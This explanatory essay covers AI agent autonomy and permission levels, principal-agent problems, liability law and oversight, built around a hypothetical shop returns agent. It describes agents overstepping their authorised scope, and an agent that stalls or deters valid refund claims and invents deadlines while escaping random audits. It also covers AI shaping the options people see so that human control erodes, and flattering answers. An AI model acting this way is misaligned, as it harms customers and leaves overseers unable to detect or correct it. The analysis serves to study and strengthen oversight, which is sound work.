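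Morris and colleagues therefore measure autonomy on a separate scale. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 1, the AI is a tool for minor subtasks. At level 2, it is a consultant that takes on a substantial role when people call on it. At level 3, it is an equal collaborator. At level 4, it leads as an expert while people give guidance, and at level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent. These names describe the AI's role. Feng and colleagues use similar names for the user's role, so a "consultant" in their framework is the person using the AI.

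Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose lower ones. A learner driver, for example, may need a car with no automation even when fully driverless cars exist. Morris and colleagues think level 5 will probably require at least Exceptional AGI. They also assume that a system at this level acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when appropriate. So an agent doesn't reach level 5 just because its owner has stopped checking its work.

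### What "cheaply" and "keep customers" leave open

The returns agent might start well by finding that one courier causes most of the breakages, switching to another and adding a layer of cardboard to each box. Costs and complaints would both fall. The main attraction of general agency is that the agent can make improvements like these, which nobody had thought to ask for.

Eventually the two aims conflict. Paying every claim immediately pleases customers but costs money, and the instruction doesn't specify how much a customer is worth. Suppose that 1,000 of the honest customers who ask for a refund each month bought a single gift and were unlikely to shop there again. The agent gives them a much longer form, and 300 of them give up. At $60 a refund, the shop saves $18,000 a month. The share of customers who buy again hardly changes, because these people wouldn't have returned anyway. The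 agent has made refunds cheaper for the shop and kept its customers, but each month 300 people with valid claims don't get their money back.

The owner could add a rule that everyone who qualifies for a refund must receive it within five days. But the agent can also write the policies, so it might decide that broken glass qualifies only if the customer reports it within an hour. She would then have to add a rule that only she can decide who qualifies. Each correction takes away some of the agent's freedom, and she can only write the corrections she thinks of.

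The owner now sets the agent's aims and boundaries, audits the results, and keeps the power to stop or withdraw the agent. She no longer approves refunds. Her position is more like that of a company's shareholders than that of a shop assistant's manager, and she faces some of the same problems shareholders do.

### Hidden information, hidden action and incomplete instructions

Economists call these principal-agent problems, because they arise when a principal delegates decisions to an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 analysis to AI agents. Their analysis divides the cost of delegation into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on "bonding" (guarantees of good behaviour), and the residual loss from decisions that differ from what the principal would have chosen.

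A human contractor could post a bond, a deposit they would lose for bad work. An AI agent such as the returns agent has no money of its own, so the company that sells it would have to provide the guarantee.

Giving an agent more authority reduces monitoring but increases the residual loss, because more of its actions can go wrong. Suppose that checking every decision costs the shop $20,000 a month and leaves $1,000 of losses. Checking only policy changes costs $3,000 and leaves $7,000, while checking nothing leaves $30,000. Checking only policy changes is cheapest, at $10,000 in total. In practice, the owner would know the cost of checking but have to guess the losses, since many come from decisions that nobody checked.

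| Means of control | Refund example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | "Run returns cheaply and keep customers" | Incomplete instructions: the aims ignore customers who won't come back |
| Boundaries | Only the owner can change who qualifies for a refund | Incomplete instructions: a long form can deter people who still qualify |
| Reports | The agent explains its main decisions each month | Hidden information: the agent has read couriers' records that the owner never sees |
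| Audits | Someone reads 200 random cases a month | Hidden action: the agent may treat a small group of customers badly |
| Stopping or withdrawal | The owner cuts off the agent's access | All three: she may not know that she has a reason to use it |

Even a fairly large audit can miss hidden action. Suppose the agent stalls 50 of the 10,000 requests each month, all from customers who seem unlikely to complain. A random sample of 200 requests would contain one of them on average, and about 36% of the time it would contain none. If the auditor found one, it would look like an ordinary delay. The owner would learn more by comparing how often different groups of customers give up, and by calling some of those who gave up.

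Asking the agent for more information has limits too. The law requires human agents to disclose important information to their principals, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that it's unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or should know. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even a principal who could observe an agent's internal states couldn't reliably infer its intent.

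Logs help, but *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that people can govern only what the records capture. The agent may also change after the principal delegates the work. If the returns agent keeps a memory of past cases, or its vendor updates the model, an audit from March may not reliably predict its behaviour in June.

Better information wouldn't help if the owner couldn't prove what she had found. LaCroix (2026) calls this problem non-verifiability in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. The owner might be confident that the long form drove customers away but unable to convince a court or the agent's vendor.

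LaCroix also argues that an employee has interests of her own, whereas an AI system has only the objectives that people give it, and that conflict arises because nobody can specify those objectives completely. This account seems too simple for agents that use language models, because developers shape a model's behaviour through training and can't write it down as a list of objectives. The results can surprise them, as they did when OpenAI shelved a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. But LaCroix is right that good intentions aren't enough, because an agent with the same goals as its owner could still act against her wishes if one of them lacked information.

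Some harms remain even when the principal gets what she wants. If the owner looks at the $18,000 and decides to keep the long form, she and the agent agree, but the 300 customers still lose their refunds. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs, and treats this as a question for institutions as well as engineers. Consumer law may protect these customers better than any instruction the owner would choose to write.

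### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues object to building agents at the top of their scale at all. Their argument has three main premises:

1. Risks to people increase as they give up more control to an agent.
2. A fully autonomous agent, which can write and run code beyond predefined constraints, could override human control.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit, while semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

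To support the claim that risks increase, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness. They expect privacy, safety and security to suffer. At the lower four levels of their scale, developers control the code an agent can access and can block its communication with outsiders. But an agent that creates its own code could cause breaches the developers didn't foresee. For other values, such as efficiency and relevance, Mitchell and colleagues expect both benefits and risks to grow.

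This is good evidence that greater autonomy creates more ways for things to go wrong. It doesn't measure how often they go wrong or how much harm results, so it can't show that the risks always outweigh the benefits.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case strongly supports human judgement before an irreversible decision. But the computers only raised an alarm, which is closer to classification than to full autonomy, so the case may be better evidence about high stakes than about high levels of agency.

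The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is harder to accept. Mitchell and colleagues write that agents offer users more assistance at each higher level because they need less guidance. They also acknowledge that some supporters of AGI expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They respond that people should always keep some control, even over AGI. This is reasonable, but it depends on the extra risks outweighing the extra benefits, which their survey doesn't establish.

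Another difficulty with their definition is that writing code doesn't have to be dangerous, as sandboxed coding agents show, and an agent can be dangerous without it. A returns agent with fixed tools but unlimited authority over a shop's money and contracts could bankrupt the shop. Under their definition, then, the danger comes mostly from acting "beyond predefined constraints". If no constraint holds an agent back, people have lost control of it almost by definition.

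*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes a similar position but defines full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives. This definition is closer to what would worry the owner, though an agent with a fixed goal and unlimited means could also do great damage.

### Can limits, low stakes or alignment answer it?

In *Bounded Autonomy*, a direct response to Mitchell and colleagues, Van Schalkwyk accuses them of presenting a false dichotomy between full autonomy and human control. He runs XMPro, a company that develops multi-agent systems, so he has an interest in the outcome. The accusation is slightly unfair, because three of the five levels on their scale divide control between people and the system, and they recommend semi-autonomous agents.

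Autonomy is a design decision, as Feng and colleagues argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a way to limit it. A company turns its operations into contracts with explicit, versioned and auditable terms, and exposes only those operations to the AI. For the shop, one contract might let the agent change couriers if the new one is insured and costs no more than the old one.

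But a complete list of permitted operations removes much of what makes general agency useful. The agent couldn't ask the glassmaker for a thicker vase unless someone had thought to allow it. With enough contracts of this kind, the returns agent would have restricted agency, which is roughly what Mitchell and colleagues want, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The main question is whether limits loose enough to allow open-ended work would still constrain a very capable agent, and the cases in which agents have already exceeded their scope give reason to doubt it.

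Another reply is that risk depends on efficacy. An agent with complete freedom inside a closed simulation might harm nobody, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection to full autonomy exempts some contained systems. This is a convincing objection to banning all fully autonomous agents, but it is little reassurance about the returns agent, which needs access to money, customers and suppliers to do its job.

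People need less control over an agent that reliably does what they intend, which is why Morris and colleagues assume such reliability at their highest level of autonomy. But the owner would have to know that the agent was reliable, and hidden information and hidden action make this difficult. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that even systems that follow people's intentions can reduce human agency, as the solutions they find increasingly affect what people choose.

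The case against full autonomy seems strongest when applied to agents that combine open-ended goals, wide access and untested limits, but it is much weaker as an argument against every agent that writes its own code.

### How groups of people could lose control gradually

People could also lose control by handing over one decision after another, even if no agent broke its limits. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, proposes a way to measure this loss of control using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

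The model concerns decisive coalitions. In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive if the group chooses an option whenever every member of the coalition prefers it. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose three managers set the shop's returns policy by majority vote. Any two of them can decide, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. The table compares this committee with four others that also vote by majority.

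| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | People only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three managers | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One manager | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three managers and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| One manager and two AI systems | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| One AI system | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reducing the committee from three managers to one is what Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. Adding two AI systems is AI enfranchisement. The three managers can still outvote the systems, but only if they all agree. Once two managers leave, the remaining one needs at least one system's vote to win, and the two systems together can outvote her.

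Moon and Boudreaux's third pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach people. Suppose the three managers still hold all the votes and have to choose what to offer customers whose glass arrives broken.

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refund | Replacement | Store credit |
| Ben | Replacement | Store credit | Refund |
| Cara | Store credit | Refund | Replacement |

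If an AI system shows the managers only refund and replacement, refund wins with the votes of Ana and Cara. If it shows only replacement and store credit, replacement wins. If it shows only store credit and refund, store credit wins. The system can get any of the three results by leaving out one option, without casting a vote. The managers still form the same three decisive coalitions, so someone who looked only at the voting rule would see no change.

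This kind of influence could easily arise with the returns agent. If it sends the owner two proposals each month, she may feel in control because she chooses between them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, since people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion of agency has an end state where a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also meet this condition, as would a committee of five people that acts only when unanimous. Whether the condition indicates a loss of human control therefore depends on who is in the coalition.

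The mathematics doesn't explain why people couldn't reverse the change, but Boudreaux gives three practical reasons. The AI systems in control would have to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be expensive and complicated. These reasons are plausible, but their strength will vary. For example, the shop could replace its returns agent more easily than a government could rebuild a department it had closed ten years earlier.

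The model also assumes that we can identify who takes part in a decision and what rule combines their views. This assumption suits committees and elections better than an agent that makes thousands of small choices without a vote. Membership can also be a misleading measure of human control. A manager who approves everything still counts as a person, while an AI system that votes exactly as an absent manager instructed counts as AI, even though it might preserve her control.

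Moon and Boudreaux provide ways to measure human control, but no evidence that a particular organisation has lost it. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. A falling override rate may mean that people are losing control or that the system has improved. It would be more worrying if people also had less time to decide, or if they kept accepting recommendations that later turned out to be wrong.

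Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if needed. The shop's owner could test this by switching the agent off for an ordinary week to see whether her staff can still pay refunds, deal with the couriers and explain the current policy. If they can't, she may be reluctant to stop the agent even when she has a good reason to.

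## What a system can do and what it is allowed to do

The shop's owner could buy an agent that can run the whole returns operation and use it only to suggest replies. It would have the capability of a general agent but permission only to generate text. Employers often limit people in the same way. A new accountant may know how to pay a supplier but still need a manager's signature.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turn this distinction into a procedure for companies. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and describe two agents it uses.

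### Five levels of capability and five of permission

The procedure gives each system two ratings, one from C1 to C5 for what it can do and one from A1 to A5 for what it is allowed to do.

| Level | Capability (C) | Example | Permission (A) | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns when called | Image recogniser | "Hands on" | Do the work, calling the system for small tasks |
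| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Forecasts of when a machine needs maintenance | "Instructions on" | Ask for advice, then decide and act |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person defines | Data analysis agent | "Eyes on" | Supervise the system's actions |
| 4 | Works out the steps towards an open-ended goal and completes them | Advanced coding agent | "Mind on" | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
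| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring itself and adapting | Unmanned factory | "Mind off" | Set policies in advance |

A system's capability level limits its permission level, so a C3 system can run at A3 or below. Reviewers first assess the capability, then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether people can undo the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower permission level. If it is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system before using it.

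The hardest step is deciding which risks are acceptable, and Zheng and colleagues rely on ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires to do it. Another company could follow the same procedure with its own questionnaire and give the same system a different permission level. The researchers plan to study how much reviewers' judgements vary.

The ceiling also works badly for simple systems whose outputs take effect automatically. A fraud classifier is at C1, so it can't go above A1, where people are "hands on". But if the shop's software refuses every refund the classifier flags, nobody is involved. The procedure is meant for agents, and a company that uses it would need a separate rule for such systems.

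### A data-repair agent and an oil-field adviser

ExxonMobil's first system repairs gaps in the data from drilling sensors. When an employee asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent passes the work to specialist agents. One locates the gap, another reads the logs to find the cause, and another starts a backfill job, which loads the missing data. Each specialist alone is at C3, but the whole system is at C4 because the agents together break down a goal and carry it out. Assessing only the individual agents would therefore underrate the system.

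The data-repair system runs at A3, so a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. An unsupervised backfill job could corrupt data that depend on it, lower their quality without anyone noticing, or waste a lot of computing power. ExxonMobil wasn't willing to accept those risks for data its operations rely on.

The second system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who must review about 20,000 written reports a year. It searches reports and databases, reads engineering drawings, and calculates what size of equipment a well needs. It is at C3 because it plans and uses tools to finish tasks that an engineer defines. It falls short of C4 because it sends each question to one specialist along an established route instead of planning a series of steps. It runs at A2, where it can only advise.

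| | Data-repair system | Oil-field adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and permission | C4, run at A3 | C3, run at A2 |
| Can people undo a wrong action? | Yes, they can reverse a repair | Mostly no, because wrongly sized equipment is already down the well |
| Can people verify the output? | Yes, against an independent record of the data | No, they have to rely on engineering judgement |

These two facts explain why one system is allowed to act under supervision and the other isn't allowed to act at all. But the repairs are reversible only if someone notices the fault soon enough. If a backfill job corrupts a table on Monday and a manager relies on it for a decision on Tuesday, restoring the table on Wednesday won't undo the decision. Verification therefore probably matters more here than the ability to undo a repair.

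Zheng and colleagues argue that if the oil-field adviser fails at A2, the result is only a flawed recommendation, which a reviewer can catch. But the reviewer has no independent record to compare it with either. The lack of a record justifies keeping the system at A2, but it also makes mistakes harder to catch, so A2 provides less protection than the label suggests. It still seems a sensible choice, because fixed rules and physics calculations check parts of the system's work, and an engineer may know something about the well that no report mentions.

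ExxonMobil hasn't published error rates or incidents for either system in this work. The two cases show that a company can apply the procedure, but not that the procedure prevents harm.

### Why approval doesn't make an action reversible

Safin and Balta separate a system's autonomy from its "agency", by which they mean what it can perceive and change. ExxonMobil's permission levels combine the two. The company restricted the adviser mainly by limiting what it can change, so it can't act on wells or production systems. The data-repair system can change real data, and the main restriction is that people approve the consequential changes.

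Keeping these apart makes it clearer what an approval achieves. It makes a wrong payment less likely, but only reversibility makes one less costly. A simple formula separates the effects:

expected loss = N × e × (1 − a) × (1 − r) × L

Here N is the number of payments, e the share that are wrong, a the share of wrong payments the approver stops, r the share of the lost money the shop recovers, and L the size of each payment. If 2% of 1,000 payments of £40 are wrong, the shop loses £800 with no approver and no recovery. The loss falls to £400 if an approver stops half of the wrong payments, or if the bank lets the shop recover half of the money. With both, the loss is £200.

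The two safeguards each save the same amount in this example, but they fail for different reasons. If the employee starts approving without reading, a falls to zero and her approval no longer protects against mistakes. The bank's refund rules stay the same, but someone still has to notice the mistake in time to use them.

The document-sorting system in Safin and Balta's first example gained autonomy but not reach. One version required an expert to confirm each classification before the system emailed the document to a department. As the classifier improved, the designers judged that misdirected documents would be too rare to justify checking every one, and they left this checkpoint out of the version in use. The system now refers a document to an expert only when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. It has the same email tool as before, and its emails are just as hard to take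 back. Documents misclassified with high confidence go out without review, so the safety of the change depends on how accurate the confidence scores are.

### Is permission a free choice?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* claims that autonomy is a design decision. This is clearly right in one sense, because a developer can add an approval button to even a very capable agent. ExxonMobil's engineers also say they could run the data-repair system at A2 instead of A3 without reassessing its capability.

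A company may lower a system's permission to reduce its risk, but this works only if the limits hold. A C4 agent that has only a written instruction to stay at A3 may in practice do whatever its tools allow. ExxonMobil therefore relies partly on software, which passes the requesting employee's identity to each tool, caps how often the agents can loop, and keeps a log that nobody can alter. Such controls can stop an agent from using access that the employee doesn't have, but the agent could still misuse the access she does have.

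The company also has to measure capability correctly, because people design limits around what they think a system can do. If the company believes its agent can't write programs, it may not restrict what programs can reach. Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a pass mark, a tester repeats the tasks with it, first giving only approvals, then also advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level.

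An agent's level depends heavily on the pass mark someone chooses. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone, 80% with approvals and 92% with advice. If the pass mark is 90%, the agent needs its user to be a consultant, the middle of the five user roles, but if the pass mark is 75%, it needs only an approver.

The evaluation also can't easily show whether an agent is limited by its ability or its design. One agent may need approvals because it makes mistakes, and another because its developer programmed it to wait for them. The second could do far more if someone removed the approval step, so it needs stronger protection against that change. Repeating the evaluation without the approval step would help tell the two apart.

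Finally, supervision helps only if the people doing it catch dangerous actions. The testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through. A company whose approvers did no better would gain little by moving an agent from A4 to A3.

Even effective supervision doesn't help much if the supervisor is the source of the risk. Some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues compare such an agent with one that needs a simple approval first. The second agent is less autonomous, but its risks are similar if the user readily approves. Permission levels restrain the agent, not the user, so a company worried about its own employees needs to control who can approve actions or raise the level.

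People can choose any permission level for a system, but that choice alone doesn't determine its effect. A low permission level is most useful when software enforces it, someone has tested what the system could do without it, and the approvers regularly stop bad actions.

### Who answers for harm

As a system is allowed to do more, the person using it makes fewer of the decisions that could cause harm. Zheng and colleagues describe how failures change as a result. At A2, bad advice leads a person to a bad decision. At A3, the system takes an unwanted action. At A4, the cause is more often a badly designed goal or limit, and at A5 it is a failure of policy, for which the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable. Their account covers responsibility inside a company, but an outsider who is harmed might also have a claim against the developer.

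Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Soder and colleagues, applies tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation even without a contract. In a negligence case, they generally have to show that someone harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. This is difficult with agents because several companies may have built different parts, and the agent's behaviour may be hard to foresee.

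The brief proposes that liability should follow control. On its own five-level scale of autonomy, most liability would stay with the user at the lower levels and shift towards developers at the higher ones. The brief is inconsistent about where the shift begins. Its summary includes level 3 among the levels where responsibility starts to move, but its main text says the user remains liable at that level.

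Soder and colleagues also consider strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even if they took reasonable care. They think it might suit level 5 agents, and level 4 agents that lack enough built-in checks, such as approval for transactions. This would give developers a reason to add such checks, but it could also tempt them to add an approval button mainly to shift blame to the user. Courts could discourage this by asking whether a typical person could realistically have caught the error. Interface also wants developers to provide safeguards where human oversight is likely to fall short.

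Too little liability for users causes a different problem. If less control always meant less liability, a shop could protect itself by buying the most autonomous agent available and never checking it. The brief therefore proposes that users remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it as far as they can.

### The example of self-driving cars

Soder and colleagues took their idea from British law on self-driving cars, which connects responsibility to permission more precisely than their own levels do. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the self-driving test only for particular locations and circumstances. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the authorisation must also specify how to switch each self-driving feature on and off, and whether the car needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is in a position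 to control it but isn't doing so.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the car drives while an authorised feature is driving. Soder and colleagues misstate this rule at one point, writing that users are liable when they are "in charge", although they describe it correctly elsewhere. According to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a registered company is responsible for how the car drives, and a licensed operator must also oversee any journey without a user-in-charge. The Act still leaves people responsible in several situations.

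| What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car speeds while an authorised feature is driving | The company responsible for the self-driving system |
| The car asks the person to take over, the time allowed runs out, and it then runs a red light | Usually the person |
| The car stops in an illegal parking place and the person walks away | The person |
| The person tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside the authorised area | The person |
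| Someone uses a car on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight | The person who used it or allowed its use, with a possible life sentence if it kills someone |

The second row may be the most useful for AI agents. In that row, the person loses protection only after a warning and a set time to respond. An equivalent rule for agents would have to define what counts as a fair warning. A request to approve a long command, with no explanation of what it does, probably shouldn't count.

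These are criminal rules. For compensation, an earlier law from 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim of a crash caused by a self-driving car, so the victim doesn't have to work out which company wrote the faulty software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

London's first robotaxis show that permission to drive unsupervised may affect how easily an injured passenger can get compensation. Uber and the AI company Wayve began offering rides on 3 September 2026, with a safety driver ready to intervene. According to *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the law firm Anthony Gold, the 2018 rule applies only when nobody has to control or monitor the car, so the safety driver's presence probably rules out this easier route to compensation. If so, a passenger hurt by a driving error might have to prove that somebody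 was negligent, whereas a passenger in an identical car with permission to drive unsupervised would not.

There is little evidence yet on how well the British system works. The government aims to put the 2024 Act into effect in 2027 under its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, Parliament still has to approve the principles that define safe driving.

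AI agents have no comparable authorisation, so a company that buys one gets no official assurance about where it is safe to use. If the shop's agent refuses a valid refund, the customer would naturally turn to the shop at any permission level, because the shop owes the money. The explanation for the mistake depends on the level. At A2, the shop would look at the employee who followed bad advice. At A3, it should also ask whether she had enough time and information to judge the agent's proposal. At A4, the shop would question the goals and limits it set, and if the agent broke a limit that the developer had promised would hold, the shop might recover its costs from the developer.

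*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a more detailed method, which uses the interaction log to find where the work departed from what the person authorised. The method is partly based on the law on employees. An employer usually pays for harm that employees cause in doing their job, but may not have to if they were acting for their own purposes. A log could show whether the shop told the agent to refuse late claims or the agent invented the deadline. This seems fairer than assigning blame by level alone, but the shop or the developer will usually hold the log, so an injured customer would need a right to see it.

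### Article 14 and the duty to make oversight possible

Liability rules apply after harm has happened, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm. It limits companies' choice of permission level for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

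An A5 agent, which makes and carries out decisions without human intervention, would be hard to reconcile with these duties. An A3 agent fits them more easily. Even then, people who are able to step in, as Article 14 requires, may not notice when they need to. Reversing an output may also be of little use if the system has already acted on it. For example, a recruiter can overrule a rejection on the same day, but not after the job has gone to someone else.

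These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would give AI agents something closer to the authorisation a car receives. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. Other developers and other agents could read it before working with the agent.

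To get a certificate, a developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company, would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or send the agent back for changes. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

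A certificate could help the shop's owner. She can't easily test whether an agent always asks before making a large payment, but a specialist body could. The certificate would also make vendors' promises easier to compare, and after an accident it would give a court a record of what the agent was supposed to do.

The proposal has practical difficulties. Testers can show that an agent exceeded its level, but passing tests can't prove that it never will. Frequent updates could also mean constantly renewing the certificate. The developer would hold the certificate, but the shop chooses many of the tools and settings, so the shop might invalidate it without realising, for example by connecting the agent to a second bank account. This risk would be lower if payment software blocked any agent whose certificate didn't match its current tools, which would also make the certificate an enforced limit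 rather than just a description.

A certificate of autonomy also doesn't show that an agent is safe, since an agent that always asks for approval could still give the approver false information. The British authorisation for cars is more informative about safety, because it states where and when a car may drive itself, and the car must be able to do so safely and legally. A certificate for the shop's agent would be more useful if it also listed what the agent can change, the largest payment it can make and which of its actions are irreversible.

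## Whether systems move up the scale, and how fast

The shop's owner could decide never to let an AI system act on her behalf, and keep using software that only searches, scores and drafts. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether AI developers in general could also stop at such software.

### Tools that only advise

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that advanced AI could be built as a "tool" rather than an agent. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities, and was assessing an institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a safe design was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He also compared a tool's instructions with an agent's.

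| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the existing data | The same |
| 2 | Explain the result to a person | Carry out the action |

A tool and an agent could both work out that a shop should refund a broken vase immediately, but only the agent would pay the refund. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate working out what to do from doing it in nearly all modern software, so he expected even artificial general intelligence to work as a tool by default.

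He answered several objections. Some people thought that only an agent could improve itself, but he suggested running a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement to get a better tool. Others pointed out that a system has to act to collect data. He replied that it could recommend what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing some steps once they had proved reliable. If someone built an agent anyway to gain power over rivals, he thought the remedy was security against reckless programmers.

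Karnofsky was largely right that the steps are separable, since a developer can turn many agents into advisers by removing the software that runs their tool calls. He was less right about which kind of system developers would build by default. Ordinary companies now sell coding agents, and experienced users often turn off approvals.

He also saw no reason for a tool to mislead anyone. But training on people's ratings can reward a chatbot for pleasing the reader even if its answer is false, so a system that takes no actions can still push people towards a bad decision.

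### Why Gwern expected agents to win

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that people would choose agents even if tools were possible. Part of the argument is economic. As software gets faster, the person who approves its decisions takes up a growing share of the total time. If h is the person's share at the start and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

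1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

Suppose a refund takes four minutes of software time and one minute of an employee's, so h is 0.2. Making the software ten times faster makes the whole process only about 3.6 times faster, and even instant software can't make it more than five times faster. A one-minute human step would be ruinous in high-frequency trading, where firms compete over fractions of a second. It matters much less to the shop, whose customers don't mind waiting a minute, but the shop still has to pay the employee.

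People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's other argument is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose one of the last 1,000 changes to the shop's website broke the refund page. Testing the changes in order would take about 500 tests on average, but always testing the middle of the remaining range would take about ten, because each result determines which change to test next. Karnofsky could reply that a tool can suggest each test and a person can run it. A person could run ten tests this way, but not the millions of trials that training an AI system can involve.

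Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. The argument holds if the agent learns when acting doesn't help. But it concerns only capability, and an owner who could lose £10,000 a day to a faulty agent might sensibly prefer a slightly less capable tool.

Events since then have mostly supported the economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. The evidence on learning is more mixed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for actions that succeed, has driven gains in coding and maths, where software can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)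 explains. Language models still get most of their general knowledge from predicting fixed text, which requires no actions.

Neither argument shows that tools are safe. Gwern points out that drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic and can slow an area's roads for everyone. A tool with millions of users who follow its advice has a large effect on the world, even though people take every action.

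### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues revived the idea of powerful AI without agency. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. It would help human scientists, support research into safer AI, and act as a guardrail that checks agents' proposed actions.

Much of the proposal concerns how to train a system that is actually non-agentic. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in more detail. The design centers on a "Predictor", which receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

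The training data distinguish what people claim from what is true. If a customer writes that a vase arrived broken, the data record only that she wrote it, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the vase was broken. This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people's goals along with their sentences. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. If a prediction scared the shop into refusing a refund, for example, the refusal would not increase the Predictor's reward.

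The guardrail compares the chance of harm if an agent acts with the chance if it doesn't. It uses log-odds, so for probabilities p with the action and q without it, the excess is

ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[q/(1 − q)].

If the excess is above a threshold, the system withholds its output and can trigger a safe alternative. Suppose the threshold is 1, and a payment would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 5%. The excess is about 1.65, so the guardrail blocks the payment. A rise from 1% to 2% has an excess of about 0.70 and gets through. A rise from 50% to 70% would also get through, with an excess of about 0.85, so the guardrail would also need a limit on total risk.

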